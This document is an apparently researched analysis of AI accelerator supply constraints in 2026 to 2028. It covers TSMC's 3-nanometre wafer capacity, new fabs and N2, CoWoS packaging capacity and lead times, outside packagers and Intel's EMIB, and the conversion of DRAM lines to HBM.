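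Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027. These figures come from SemiAnalysis's models, not from TSMC, and include central processors and networking chips as well as accelerators. On these estimates, other customers have a much smaller share of capacity to give up at N3 than across all advanced logic, where AI used only about a tenth in 2025. Even if AI took every N3 wafer, its supply would be only about 1.7 times as large in 2026 and 1.2 times as large in 2027. Spare capacity on other processes is of little use to a chip already designed for N3. Wei says that customers need two or three years to design a complex product for an advanced process.

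The estimates also allow surprisingly fast growth in 2027. If AI's share rises from 60% to 86%, its supply of N3 wafers grows 43% even if TSMC's total N3 output stays flat. If total N3 output grows by 15%, AI's supply grows 65%, the yearly rate that AI 2027 assumes for chip production. Part of that increase replaces accelerators that TSMC used to make on N5, so the total number of AI wafers grows more slowly. AI can take this much N3 output from other customers only once, because from 2028 they would have only 14% left to give up. Further growth would have to come from new fabs or from N2.

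### Getting more from existing fabs

Wei told analysts in January that TSMC would focus on productivity in 2026 and 2027 because new fabs could not help in time. In practice, it has combined several measures, which differ widely in how much output they can add.

Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that TSMC was still converting 5-nanometre (N5) capacity to 3-nanometre (N3) in October, but gives no figure for the wafers gained. Losing N5 lines matters to AI because Nvidia's Blackwell chips are made on them, and Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubins in 2026.

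TSMC's N3 output clearly rose quickly during the shortage, but customers were still short because their demand rose even faster. Between the first and third quarters of 2026, N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 25% to 33%, while N5's fell from 36% to 28%. Total revenue grew 30%, so N3 revenue rose by roughly 70% and N5 revenue stayed about level. Revenue is only a rough guide to output, because some of the N3 increase must reflect higher prices, and some of the wafers were already in production in the first quarter, when TSMC's inventories were growing.

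Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is sending the work on some chip layers to other fabs to free N3 capacity. Manufacturers build a chip in many layers, and some don't need the most advanced machines. The gain depends on which N3 machines are the bottleneck. If those machines do 5% less work on each wafer, they can process about 5% more wafers, provided the other machines can keep up.

Wei said in January that AI tools had improved productivity in TSMC's own fabs by 1% or 2%. On N3, a gain of that size amounts to 11,000 to 22,000 wafers a year, based on total output of 1.1 million. Output must be at least about that high because the 437,000 smartphone wafers that Chiam and colleagues estimate for 2026 have to fit within the roughly 40% that AI leaves to other customers. AI's share is therefore at least 650,000 wafers.

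The table lists Chiam and colleagues' two cases of shifting wafers from smartphones to AI. It adds the number of wafers and the largest possible effect on AI's N3 supply, calculated from their figures.

| Share of smartphone N3 wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Extra Rubin GPUs | Or extra TPU v7 chips | Increase in AI's N3 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | at most 3% |
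| 25% | about 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | at most 17% |

Rounding explains why the 25% case moves five times as many wafers as the 5% case but gives seven times as many Rubins. The 25% case implies about 6.4 Rubins per wafer. At that rate the 5% case gives 140,000, which Chiam and colleagues seem to have rounded down to 0.1 million. A wafer yields about 14 TPU v7 chips, roughly twice the number of Rubins.

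Moving 5% of the smartphone wafers would thus help about as much as a 2% gain in throughput. Moving 25% would help much more, and TSMC would not necessarily have to take wafers away from anyone. Phone makers had placed orders expecting sales to grow by a few percent in 2026, but Chiam and colleagues already saw signs that sales would fall by more than 10% because more expensive memory was pushing up phone prices. Phone makers that expect to sell less will probably cut their wafer orders.

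TSMC says it does not "play favorites" among customers, while Chiam and colleagues describe AI customers as getting clear priority. TSMC's revenue figures don't show which account is right. Smartphones' share of revenue fell from 26% in the first quarter to 21% in the third, but smartphone revenue rose slightly, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Phone chips are also moving to N2, so the number of N3 wafers made for phones could have fallen even as total phone revenue grew.

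TSMC's revenue forecasts for 2026 suggest how much all the measures achieved together. In January it expected revenue to grow by close to 30% that year, and by October it expected about 44%. The October forecast puts revenue about 11% above the January one, although new capital spending could add almost nothing in that time. Higher prices and a cautious first forecast probably account for part of the difference, so the extra output was probably less than 11%. A forecaster might reasonably allow a determined manufacturer an 11% gain in one year, but that equals only about two and a half months of growth at 65% a year.

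### The new N3 fabs

In April 2026 TSMC announced that it would break with its usual practice and add N3 capacity. The plan included a new fab in Tainan, the second fab in Arizona, and a change of process for the second fab in Kumamoto. In October TSMC added another Tainan fab to the plan. Liu reports in *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* that strong customer demand prompted the decision.

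| Fab | TSMC's target for N3 volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, announced April 2026 | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, announced October 2026 | first half of 2028 |
| Kumamoto, second fab | 2028 |

None of these fabs will ease the shortage in 2026, and the two that open in 2027 will still be ramping up at the end of that year. Suppose the Tainan fab due in 2027 starts volume production in April and ramps up to full output at a steady rate over 18 months. In 2027 it would make about 19% of its full annual output. If it starts in January and ramps up over a year, the figure is 50%. If it starts at the end of June and takes two years, the figure is 6%. Most of the relief from these orders therefore comes in 2028 and 2029, as Wei said of the 2026 budget.

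TSMC announced the Tainan fab due in 2027 only 8 to 15 months before its target date, and the one due in 2028 14 to 21 months before. Both intervals are shorter than the lead time of two to two and a half years, probably because work began before the announcements rather than because TSMC has found a way to build much faster. Recent Taiwanese fabs have needed 21 to 24 months from the start of construction to production. At that pace, construction of the fab due in 2027 would have begun between January and September 2025, at least six months before TSMC announced it, and construction of the fab due in 2028 would have begun between January and September 2026.

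This is an inference from typical building times. TSMC may have started these buildings for another process and then assigned them to N3, or it may have had part of the site ready. In January it was already moving up existing fab schedules wherever it could. In either case, the time from public announcement to production is shorter than the full lead time, so a forecaster who used it would be too optimistic about fabs that TSMC hasn't started.

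Building in Tainan also saves time at the start of a project. TSMC has completed 20 wafer and packaging plants in the city's science park, according to Newtalk's *台積電宣布臺南再蓋新廠* (2026). The city government has promised to help the new N3 fab obtain land, water and power, and to speed up its permits. For a separate 2-nanometre fab in the city's Anding district, TSMC's construction team approached the mayor about land at the end of 2025. The city had already planned and zoned an industrial area there, so it could commit to handing over the land within three months, and the two sides signed a contract in June 2026. A prepared site can shorten the six months that Exyte allows for permits and design in Taiwan, but it can do little to shorten construction.

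Tight equipment supply may also cause delays. In July, TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, foresaw no bottlenecks in the company's expansion. By October he acknowledged that equipment was in short supply, but said TSMC had prepared with its suppliers well in advance, according to the transcript in 张.

### How much N2 can help

TSMC is expanding its 2-nanometre family much faster than N3, because before the shortage it had already chosen N2 for its new buildings in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025 and rose from 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 to 8% in the third.

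On the July call, a Goldman Sachs analyst recalled that TSMC had shown N2 capacity growing about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei answered that the figure was now higher. At 70% a year, capacity in 2028 would be 2.9 times that of 2026. TSMC now expects N2 capacity to more than double in 2027 alone, so it would have to grow by at most about 45% in 2028 to meet the older plan. The analyst put growth in combined N3 and N5 capacity at 25% a year from 2022 to 2027.

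N2's growth rate is high partly because production has only just begun, and few of the new wafers will go directly into AI accelerators. According to Chiam and colleagues, AMD's MI400 uses N2 for its computing dies but N3 for other parts, and Google's next TPUs stay on N3. For the next year or so, N2 will help AI mainly by freeing N3 capacity as phone chips move to N2. The shortage is probably speeding up this move, which Chiam and colleagues expect to account for part of the rise in AI's share of N3 in 2027.

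In January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage a year from 2024 to 2029, a nine- to tenfold increase over the five years. Wei said in July that growth now looked stronger, but he gave no new number. Part of the forecast revenue growth comes from price increases, so the number of wafers would grow more slowly. A scenario in which AI chip production grows 65% a year through 2029 probably needs more wafers than TSMC planned for when it set its original 2026 budget.

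TSMC's spending in 2027 will largely determine how much capacity it can add in 2029 and 2030. The company says it is too early to give a figure. 张, citing Bloomberg, reports that analysts' estimates average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. These would be 21% to 45% above the midpoint of the 2026 spending range, but rising tool prices would absorb some of the increase.

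### Why TSMC orders less than its customers want

TSMC discounts its customers' forecasts because it bears the cost of any idle fab. Asked in January whether AI demand was real, Wei said he was "very nervous" too, and that investing more than $50 billion a year without care would be a "big disaster". He had spent three or four months questioning cloud companies, which showed him evidence that AI was helping their businesses, and he had also checked their finances. TSMC has since examined data centres' buildings, racks and power supplies to make sure its chips won't end up in storage, and by October it was sending teams to inspect sites in the United States.

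A manufacturer might sensibly wait to build even when it thinks the demand is probably real. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and, when full, brings in $8 billion a year after running costs. TSMC can build now or wait a year to find out whether the demand will last. Waiting loses it $8 billion in income if the demand is real, while building now loses it $20 billion if the demand disappears. Building now is therefore the better bet only if TSMC is more than 71% sure of the demand. If it could recover half the cost by using the building and machines for something else, the threshold would fall to 56%. The income figure is invented, but any plant that costs several years of its own earnings has the same imbalance.

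Because TSMC dominates the market, it loses even less by waiting. A customer that cannot get a wafer this year has few other places to go and may well buy it next year, so TSMC loses less than a full year's income. The shortage has not hurt its profits. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because its fabs were fuller. Most of the harm from the missing chips falls on AI companies, which don't decide how many fabs TSMC builds.

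TSMC will not necessarily always choose to build too little, because a long shortage gives customers a reason to pay for designs at Samsung or Intel. Chiam and colleagues note that Samsung has already won Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips, which it shares with TSMC, and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. These rivals can do little for N3 customers in 2026 or 2027, since a customer needs at least three years to prepare a product for a new process and ramp it up. They could take business from TSMC later in the decade, and in October Wei said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC has doubled its budget since 2024, which suggests that it now sees underbuilding as the greater risk.

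TSMC last confirmed that budget on 15 October, before AI shares fell sharply in November. Construction of its fifth Arizona fab still began on 4 December. If TSMC becomes more cautious, wafer output in 2027 will change little, because most of that year's capacity is already running or close to completion. Fewer orders now would mainly reduce supply from 2029 onward. They would also reduce some of the additions planned for 2028 if TSMC delays the machines for unfinished buildings.

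## CoWoS packaging: how output doubled each year from 2023 to 2025

TSMC could do little within a year to ease its shortage of 3-nanometre wafers, but it expanded CoWoS packaging much faster. It planned to double packaging capacity in 2024 and again in 2025. Estimates from its suppliers suggest that it did so and then came close to doubling capacity a third time in 2026. It could expand this fast partly because a packaging line is simpler and cheaper than a fab, and partly because it already had buildings or could buy them. A forecast that extends the doubling for several more years therefore has to allow for the time needed to construct new buildings.

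### How CoWoS assembly works

The processor dies in an accelerator exchange data with their memory through many thousands of connections, far more than an ordinary circuit board can carry. Engineers call the thin layer of wiring that carries them in CoWoS an interposer. TSMC assembles a whole wafer of accelerators at a time, in roughly five steps:

1. TSMC makes the interposer wafer. In the original version of CoWoS, this is a sheet of silicon with layers of wiring on top and copper-filled holes running down into it. In a newer version, which Nvidia uses for its Blackwell chips, small silicon bridges set in resin carry the densest wiring.
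2. Machines place tested processor dies and memory stacks on the wafer and solder them to it through tiny bumps. This is the "chip on wafer" part of the name.
3. Resin fills the gaps around the dies. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper shows, then adds larger solder bumps.
4. A saw cuts the wafer into separate modules.
5. Machines mount each module on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board, and add a lid. Testers then check the finished package.

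The processor dies and memory go in at the second step, so any later mistake destroys expensive parts. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* gives a yield of 98% for the largest CoWoS packages in mass production, so TSMC has almost nothing to gain from better packaging yields.

Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers per month. The number of accelerators on each wafer depends on package size, which TSMC gives in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. TSMC's largest packages in mass production measure 5.5 reticles, and TrendForce reports plans for a 14-reticle package with 20 HBM stacks in 2028. If the packages are square, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about nine at 5.5 reticles but only three at 14. TSMC would then need three times as many wafers to make the same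 number of packages, even though each package is only 2.5 times as large, because large squares waste more of a round wafer.

When packages are growing, doubling the number of CoWoS wafers less than doubles the number of accelerators, so forecasts that assume the two rise in proportion will be too high. Each 14-reticle package would do more computing, though, which would offset some of the shortfall.

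TSMC plans to reduce the waste by assembling packages on rectangular panels, a method it calls CoPoS. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production in 2028 or 2029, starting with Nvidia's Feynman chips. Panels will therefore add little output before 2028.

### Why a packaging line is quicker and cheaper to add

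The wiring on an interposer is much coarser than the circuits of a processor, so TSMC can print it with lithography machines that are several generations old, without the extreme-ultraviolet machines that a leading-edge fab needs. Much of the remaining work is bonding, moulding, grinding and cleaning. TechSpot names GPTC and Scientech among the likely suppliers. They make wet benches and spin processors, which wash and treat wafers with chemicals.

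Engineers can also qualify a packaging line sooner than a fab. Epoch AI estimates that packaging happens only about eight weeks before shipment, so a trial batch gives results much earlier than one in a fab. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has also cut the time to move a CoWoS process from development to high-volume production by 30% compared with earlier generations.

A packaging plant can also use a cleanroom with lower standards than a leading-edge fab's, and a factory built for another purpose may already have the floor space, power and water.

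TSMC doesn't publish the cost of a CoWoS line, but its budget gives an upper limit. On its July call, TSMC allocated 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital spending, or $6 billion to $12.8 billion, to packaging, testing, mask making and other items. Its suppliers expect it to add about 70,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027. Even if the whole $12.8 billion went to that expansion, the cost would be about $180 million for each thousand wafers a month. TSMC's original plan for its first Arizona fab was $12 billion for 20,000 wafers a month, or $600 million per thousand, at 2020 prices and for an older process than N3. Packaging capacity therefore costs less than a third as much per wafer, and probably far less, since the budget also covers testing and mask making.

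A finished CoWoS wafer sells for around $10,000 on average, about the same as a 7-nanometre logic wafer, according to TrendForce, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. A thousand wafers a month would therefore bring in $120 million a year, compared with an investment of at most $180 million. TSMC has to cover running costs from that revenue, but it still risks much less by building a packaging line too early than by building a fab too early.

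Packaging can still run short of particular machines. On the July call, Wei described moving money between chipmaking and packaging to buy whichever tools were the bottleneck. Some customers' products now need so much testing that TSMC had to spend more on testers.

### Capacity from 2022 to 2027

TSMC publishes growth rates for CoWoS but not wafer counts. The available estimates come from trade publications that quote equipment suppliers and investors, and several may rely on the same few sources.

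东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) gives the longest series, citing equipment makers on what TSMC has told them. They put monthly capacity at a little over 30,000 wafers in 2024, 70,000 in 2025 and more than 130,000 at the end of 2026. The target for 2027 is about 200,000, which they consider low. Optimists in the market expect 240,000 to 260,000 by the end of that year.

Other estimates are fairly close. TrendForce's *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (2024) gives 35,000 for 2024, while TechSpot gives 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024 and expected 80,000 for 2025. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that capacity could reach 120,000 to 140,000 that year. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 130,000 for the end of 2026 and 260,000 by 2028, which could mean the start or the end of that year.

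| End of year | Wafers per month | Factor over previous year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11,000–14,000 | – | calculated from TSMC's growth rate for 2022–2027 |
| 2023 | 15,000–20,000 | 1.1–1.8 | half the 2024 estimates, since TSMC planned to double capacity in 2024 |
| 2024 | 30,000–40,000 | about 2 | 东方财富网, TrendForce, TechSpot |
| 2025 | 70,000–80,000 | 1.8–2.7 | 东方财富网, TechSpot |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | 1.5–2.0 | 东方财富网, TrendForce, AsiaAI.FYI |
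| 2027 (planned) | 200,000–260,000 | 1.4–2.2 | 东方财富网 |

The factors have wide ranges because they combine the highest estimate for one year with the lowest for another. In the equipment makers' series, capacity grew by a factor of slightly more than 2 in 2025 and about 1.9 in 2026, and the target for 2027 implies about 1.5. Percentage growth therefore slowed a little in 2026. But the amount of capacity TSMC added rose from at most 40,000 wafers a month in 2025 to about 60,000 in 2026, and it plans to add 70,000 in 2027. If the optimistic forecasts for 2027 are right, capacity would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 that year, and growth would hardly have slowed.

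TrendForce cites investors who project capacity of 1.3 million units in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. If the units are wafers, capacity would average about 108,000 a month in 2026 and 167,000 in 2027, close to the midpoints between the equipment makers' year-end figures, which are 100,000 and 165,000.

TSMC's own growth rates also fit. According to TechSpot, the company told investors in October 2024 that capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025. At its technology symposium in May 2026, TSMC forecast growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total. Dividing the 200,000 to 260,000 wafers for 2027 by 19 gives the 2022 figures in the table.

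TSMC had planned much slower growth. *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026* (Shilov, 2024) reports a plan announced in May 2024 to grow by over 60% a year, which would multiply the 2023 level by about four by the end of 2026. The doublings of 2024 and 2025 and a factor of 1.9 in 2026 multiply it by more than seven. TSMC could build far more than planned because it had until 2025 or early 2026 to order most of the machines it added in 2026.

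TSMC also had little choice but to build more CoWoS capacity. It said in May 2026 that demand for AI accelerator wafers would grow 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or about 82% a year, almost exactly the growth rate of CoWoS capacity. Its combined capacity for 3- and 5-nanometre wafers has been growing by only about 25% a year, so AI chips got most of their extra logic wafers by taking a larger share of that capacity. But there was almost no CoWoS capacity to take from other customers. Even when the four big US chip designers' share had fallen to about 85%, taking the rest would have increased their supply by at most 18%.

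### Zhunan, Tainan and Chiayi

TSMC began building a large packaging plant at Zhunan in northern Taiwan in 2020, before the AI boom, and opened it in June 2023. Construction took two and a half to three and a half years, which is no faster than building a fab. But the plant opened just as orders for AI accelerators were rising rapidly, so TSMC could install additional lines without waiting for a building.

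Zhunan has since expanded. A second building, AP6B, received its occupancy permit on 3 December 2024, according to TrendForce, and Tom's Hardware listed three buildings there as operating in June 2026. Some of the space is for SoIC rather than CoWoS. SoIC is a TSMC technology that stacks dies directly on top of each other, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that the site could approach 10,000 SoIC wafers a month.

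TSMC saved time in Tainan by converting an existing display plant into a packaging site, called AP8. It agreed to buy the plant from the Taiwanese panel maker Innolux in August 2024. By December 2024 it was aiming for small-scale production at the end of 2025, 16 months after the agreement. Tom's Hardware listed the plant as operating in June 2026, so the first output came at most 22 months after the agreement, even if TSMC missed its target.

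Tom's Hardware expected the plant to exceed 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month by late 2026, about 28 months after the purchase. Since the plant had produced little or nothing before 2026, it would account for up to two thirds of the 60,000 wafers a month that TSMC added that year.

In late 2024, supply-chain sources estimated that AP8's floor space could support 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month but expected TSMC to use part of it for other kinds of packaging. TMTPost's *TSMC to Raise CoWoS Capacity Targets for 2026–2027* (2026) reported in January that TSMC now planned to add a second plant there and devote both to CoWoS.

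The site at Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, is the best recent example of a new building. Construction began in May 2024, and the steel frame was going up by December. Tom's Hardware listed the site, AP7, as operating in June 2026, 25 months after the start. That is an upper limit on the time to first output, but the listing doesn't show that Chiayi was producing CoWoS at volume. TSMC originally intended the site mainly for other packaging technologies, and TMTPost reported that the company would convert the SoIC line there to CoWoS.

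The Chiayi packaging plant took about as long to build as a fast Taiwanese fab. Construction takes a similar amount of time for both kinds of plant, so packaging loses much of its speed advantage when it needs a new building. TSMC is trying to shorten construction too. DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) reports that crews work around the clock at almost all of TSMC's new plants.

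### Arizona

TSMC's packaging project in Arizona is much slower. The company announced two packaging plants there in March 2025, but by May 2026 it had not started work on the first. It expected to start later that year, and in July it added more packaging plants to its plans.

If construction began in the second half of 2026 and takes 25 months, as at Chiayi, the first plant could open between the middle of 2028 and early 2029. According to VerWey's figures, American fabs took about 43% longer to build than Taiwanese ones in the 2010s. If this plant also takes 43% longer, it would open in the second half of 2029. Across both estimates, the time from announcement to first output would be 40 to 57 months.

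Until the packaging plant opens, wafers from TSMC's Arizona fabs need packaging elsewhere, and AsiaAI.FYI notes that they may have to go to Taiwan. A new American fab therefore increases the number of accelerators only if TSMC's lines in Taiwan or an outside company has the capacity to package its output.

### Lead times for packaging

The fastest way to add capacity is to put more machines into a finished building. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports that equipment makers need at least seven to nine months from order to shipment. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave eight months in October. Assuming installation and qualification take another two to four months, the total is 9 to 13 months.

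TSMC's experience in 2026 supports this. Its original target for the end of the year was 110,000 wafers a month, and the equipment makers now expect more than 130,000. According to TMTPost, TSMC decided around January to raise its targets. It therefore seems to have added another 20,000 wafers a month in about 11 months, although part of the gain may have come from converting the SoIC line instead of buying machines.

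| Way of adding capacity | Months to first output | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in a finished building | 9–13 | delivery times, plus an assumed 2–4 months for installation |
| Converted factory | 16–22 | Tainan, from purchase |
| New building in Taiwan | up to 25–31 | Chiayi, plus up to six months for permits and design |
| New building in the United States | 40–57 | Arizona, from announcement (estimate) |

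A forecast of when a plant will reach full output has to include time for the ramp. At Tainan the ramp took about a year, which reduced cumulative output roughly as much as a six-month delay would have.

The deadline for ordering machines that will add output by the end of 2027 falls between the end of November 2026 and the end of March 2027. TSMC gave its suppliers an estimate of its 2027 equipment needs in early 2026, but in July they were still waiting for it to divide the orders among them. They worried that the delay would force them to cut prices and deliver late. In July, much of the capacity increase planned for 2027 was not yet on order, because TSMC was building the plants but had not ordered all the machines. A packaging line would be set back by a few months at most if TSMC placed the orders by the end of 2026, whereas such a delay would ruin the schedule of a fab that depends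 on scarce lithography machines.

TSMC could still get output by the end of 2028 from converted factories, which it would have to buy between the end of February and the end of August 2027. The cutoff for a new building in Taiwan passed between May and November 2026, so output by the end of 2028 depends heavily on the plants TSMC already has under way. According to 张, TSMC said in October that it would build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years, without saying how many of each.

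For packaging, the one-year lead time for a quick addition is therefore a fair estimate only while TSMC has finished buildings to fill. To grow 65% a year from 130,000 wafers a month, TSMC would need a capacity of about 354,000 by the end of 2028. If it reaches its target of 200,000 in 2027, it would have to add 154,000 in 2028, nearly four times the expected output of the first Tainan plant. If every addition required a new building with a 27-month lead time, TSMC would need to have 2.1 times its present capacity on order, compared with 0.65 times for a one-year lead time.

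### Outside packagers and Intel

TSMC's customers can also send work to outsourced assembly and test companies, which package chips that other companies have made. The most important are Taiwan's ASE, which owns another large packager, SPIL, and America's Amkor. TrendForce reported in June 2026 that such companies were adding 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month of CoWoS-type capacity. Together with TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000, that would bring the industry's capacity to 170,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, with the outside companies providing about 30%.

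That total may be too high. Outside packagers have long handled the last stage of CoWoS for TSMC, mounting finished modules on substrates. If TSMC does the first part of the work and ASE does the second, a wafer uses capacity at both companies but yields only one wafer's worth of accelerators. The two figures can be added together only where the outside company does the whole job.

Orders are reaching these companies, though. In *Foundry 2.0*, a forecast from the market research firm IDC, Zeng (2026) attributes much of ASE's growth to TSMC's continuing shortage of CoWoS capacity. Zeng expects the whole outsourced packaging industry to grow 15% in 2026. That figure is modest because much of the industry's business is ordinary packaging for phones, cars and computers. AsiaAI.FYI reports that Nvidia and the cloud companies are also turning to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer of older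 types of chips.

Intel's alternative, EMIB, places small silicon bridges inside the substrate only where two dies meet. It doesn't need a large interposer, so customers can make very large packages without running into the limits of a round wafer. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. According to SemiMedia, some customers also like that Intel manufactures in the United States. SemiMedia also reports that SPIL has a similar technology called FOEB.

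Intel's packaging business was so small in 2025 that it could grow several times over and still take only a small part of the work. Tom's Hardware puts Intel's contract-manufacturing revenue from outside customers that year at $307 million, mostly for advanced packaging. According to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, packaging made up slightly more than 10% of TSMC's 2025 revenue, which comes to over $12 billion, about 40 times Intel's figure.

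Wei told analysts in July that he welcomed EMIB-T and hoped it would succeed. "The technology looks good, according to the newspaper," he said. TSMC would benefit commercially because it earns most of its money from wafers and cannot sell more of them to a customer who has nowhere to package them.

All of these companies still compete for some of the same supplies. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) found in April that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment, substrates and packaging materials. EMIB depends especially on substrates because its bridges sit inside them. Moving an order from TSMC to Intel eases a shortage of CoWoS lines but may worsen a shortage of substrates.

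### How short packaging was in 2026

Analysts and TSMC described the shortage differently during 2026. In March, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis saw 3-nanometre wafers, not packaging, as the main limit. In June, investors cited by TrendForce expected the gap between CoWoS supply and demand to narrow from about 20% to about 10% by the end of the year. Then in July, Wei said that packaging was limiting his customers' growth.

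These statements conflict less than they seem to. With a 10% shortage, some customers still can't ship all the accelerators they could sell. TSMC's supply of N3 wafers also grew quickly after March, and every additional accelerator wafer needed packaging.

Wei had some reason to emphasise the shortage. He was answering a question about whether Intel's technology threatened TSMC, and it is more comfortable to say that a rival is taking surplus orders than that it is winning customers. But later reports support him. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, described outside packagers expanding that same month. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, found that 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS were all still in short supply in September. In October, Tom's Hardware relayed a report that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by as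 much as 20%, though TSMC has not confirmed it.

Such a price rise would do little to reduce demand, because an accelerator sells for tens of thousands of dollars. The rise would add $2,000 to the price of a $10,000 wafer, or about $220 for each of nine large packages.

The investors' forecast also depends on demand growing fairly slowly. Suppose TSMC could package 100,000 wafers a month in the middle of 2026 and 130,000 at the end. If demand exceeded capacity by 20% and then by 10%, it rose from 120,000 to 143,000, or 19%. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI accelerators, rose 20% in the second quarter and 22% in the third, or 46% over the two quarters. Some of that came from higher prices and from chips that don't use CoWoS, but demand for packaging probably grew faster than the investors assumed. The evidence therefore favours Wei's account for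 the second half of 2026.

SemiMedia cites a TrendForce forecast that the shortage may ease slightly in 2027, as TSMC increases capacity by more than 60% and outsources more work. Even from the investors' lower figure for the end of 2026, growth of 65% would bring demand to about 236,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. That is 18% more than TSMC's target of 200,000, so the shortage would get worse unless outside packagers made up the difference. If TSMC instead reached 240,000 to 260,000, it could meet all of this demand itself.

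## High-bandwidth memory: fast conversion of old lines, slow building of new plants

Extra CoWoS lines produce more accelerators only if there are enough HBM stacks for those accelerators. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron can raise HBM output within months by shifting production from ordinary memory, and they met much of the early demand from AI that way. By 2026 ordinary memory was scarce too. A new memory fab takes from just under two years to more than three to produce its first wafers, so HBM supply in 2027 and 2028 depends mostly on plants the three companies had approved by early 2026.

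### How memory makers build an HBM stack

HBM consists of DRAM chips, the kind of memory that computers and phones use for the data they are working on. Production has four main steps:

1. A memory fab makes wafers of DRAM chips, with much the same machines it uses for ordinary memory.
2. Machines etch thousands of tiny holes through the wafers and fill them with metal. Engineers call these vertical connections through-silicon vias, or TSVs.
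3. The manufacturer grinds the wafers thin, cuts them up and bonds the chips on top of one another, usually 8 or 12 of them, above a base chip that links the stack to the processor.
4. Testers check the finished stack before it goes to a packaging line.

A single bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of 12-layer stacks work, but only 85% of 16-layer ones.

The DRAM wafers have to come from a full-scale fab, but the later steps need much less equipment and can go into existing buildings. When SK Hynix announced a new memory fab in April 2024, it said it had been adding TSV lines at M15, a neighbouring plant in Cheongju, South Korea, that otherwise makes flash memory.

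HBM therefore has a short lead time for stacking and a long one for wafers. 권 (2026) reports in *AI 불확실 우려에도 수요 견고”…SK하이닉스, HBM4 생산능력 더 키운다* that in mid-November SK Hynix was discussing orders for machines to bond, cut and inspect HBM4, the newest generation. The company wanted the new lines fully running in the first half of 2027, at most seven and a half months later. New machines on a CoWoS line take 9 to 13 months, so either the suppliers had prepared in advance or SK Hynix's schedule is optimistic.

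Spending on HBM can also increase output much sooner than spending on a logic fab. In its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), Micron raised its yearly budget from $18 billion to about $20 billion, mainly to make more HBM and more DRAM on its newest process during 2026.

A fab can switch DRAM wafers from ordinary memory to HBM without any new construction. Producing, stacking and testing the first HBM stacks probably takes about half a year. In Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026), an SK Hynix executive said the company reviews its production plans every month.

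Converting old lines is how memory makers could raise HBM output by a factor of about 2.5 in 2024, when SK Hynix had only just approved the first of its new fabs for AI memory. Suppose HBM used 5% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2023. Raising that share to 12.5% would multiply HBM output by 2.5 and take only about 8% of the wafers used for ordinary memory. The 5% is illustrative, but any small share gives much the same result. Memory makers were also coming out of a severe downturn in 2023, so some of their lines were probably underused.

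### What conversion costs in ordinary memory

Each bit of HBM takes up far more wafer space than a bit of ordinary memory, because the chips need room for the vias and a very wide connection to the processor, and more of them are lost during stacking. SK Hynix put the ratio at "at least twice" in 2024. In December 2025, Micron put it at 3 to 1 compared with DDR5, the current standard for ordinary memory. By June 2026, Micron put it above 3 to 1, according to S&P Global (2026). Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach 4 to 1 with HBM4 and exceed that with HBM4E in 2027.

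They also calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to about 7% of all DRAM demand in 2026, or nearly 80% of HBM demand. This implies that HBM makes up about 9% of DRAM bits. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit as other DRAM, it uses about 23% of DRAM wafers. If it needs four times as many, it uses about 28%.

Suppose HBM output doubles while the number of wafers and the memory on each wafer stay the same. The table starts from 100 units of memory, 9 of them HBM.

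| Ordinary memory left | HBM needs 3× the wafers per bit | HBM needs 4× the wafers per bit |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 91 | 91 |
| After HBM doubles | 64 (30% less) | 55 (40% less) |
| After HBM doubles again | 10 (89% less) | not enough wafers |

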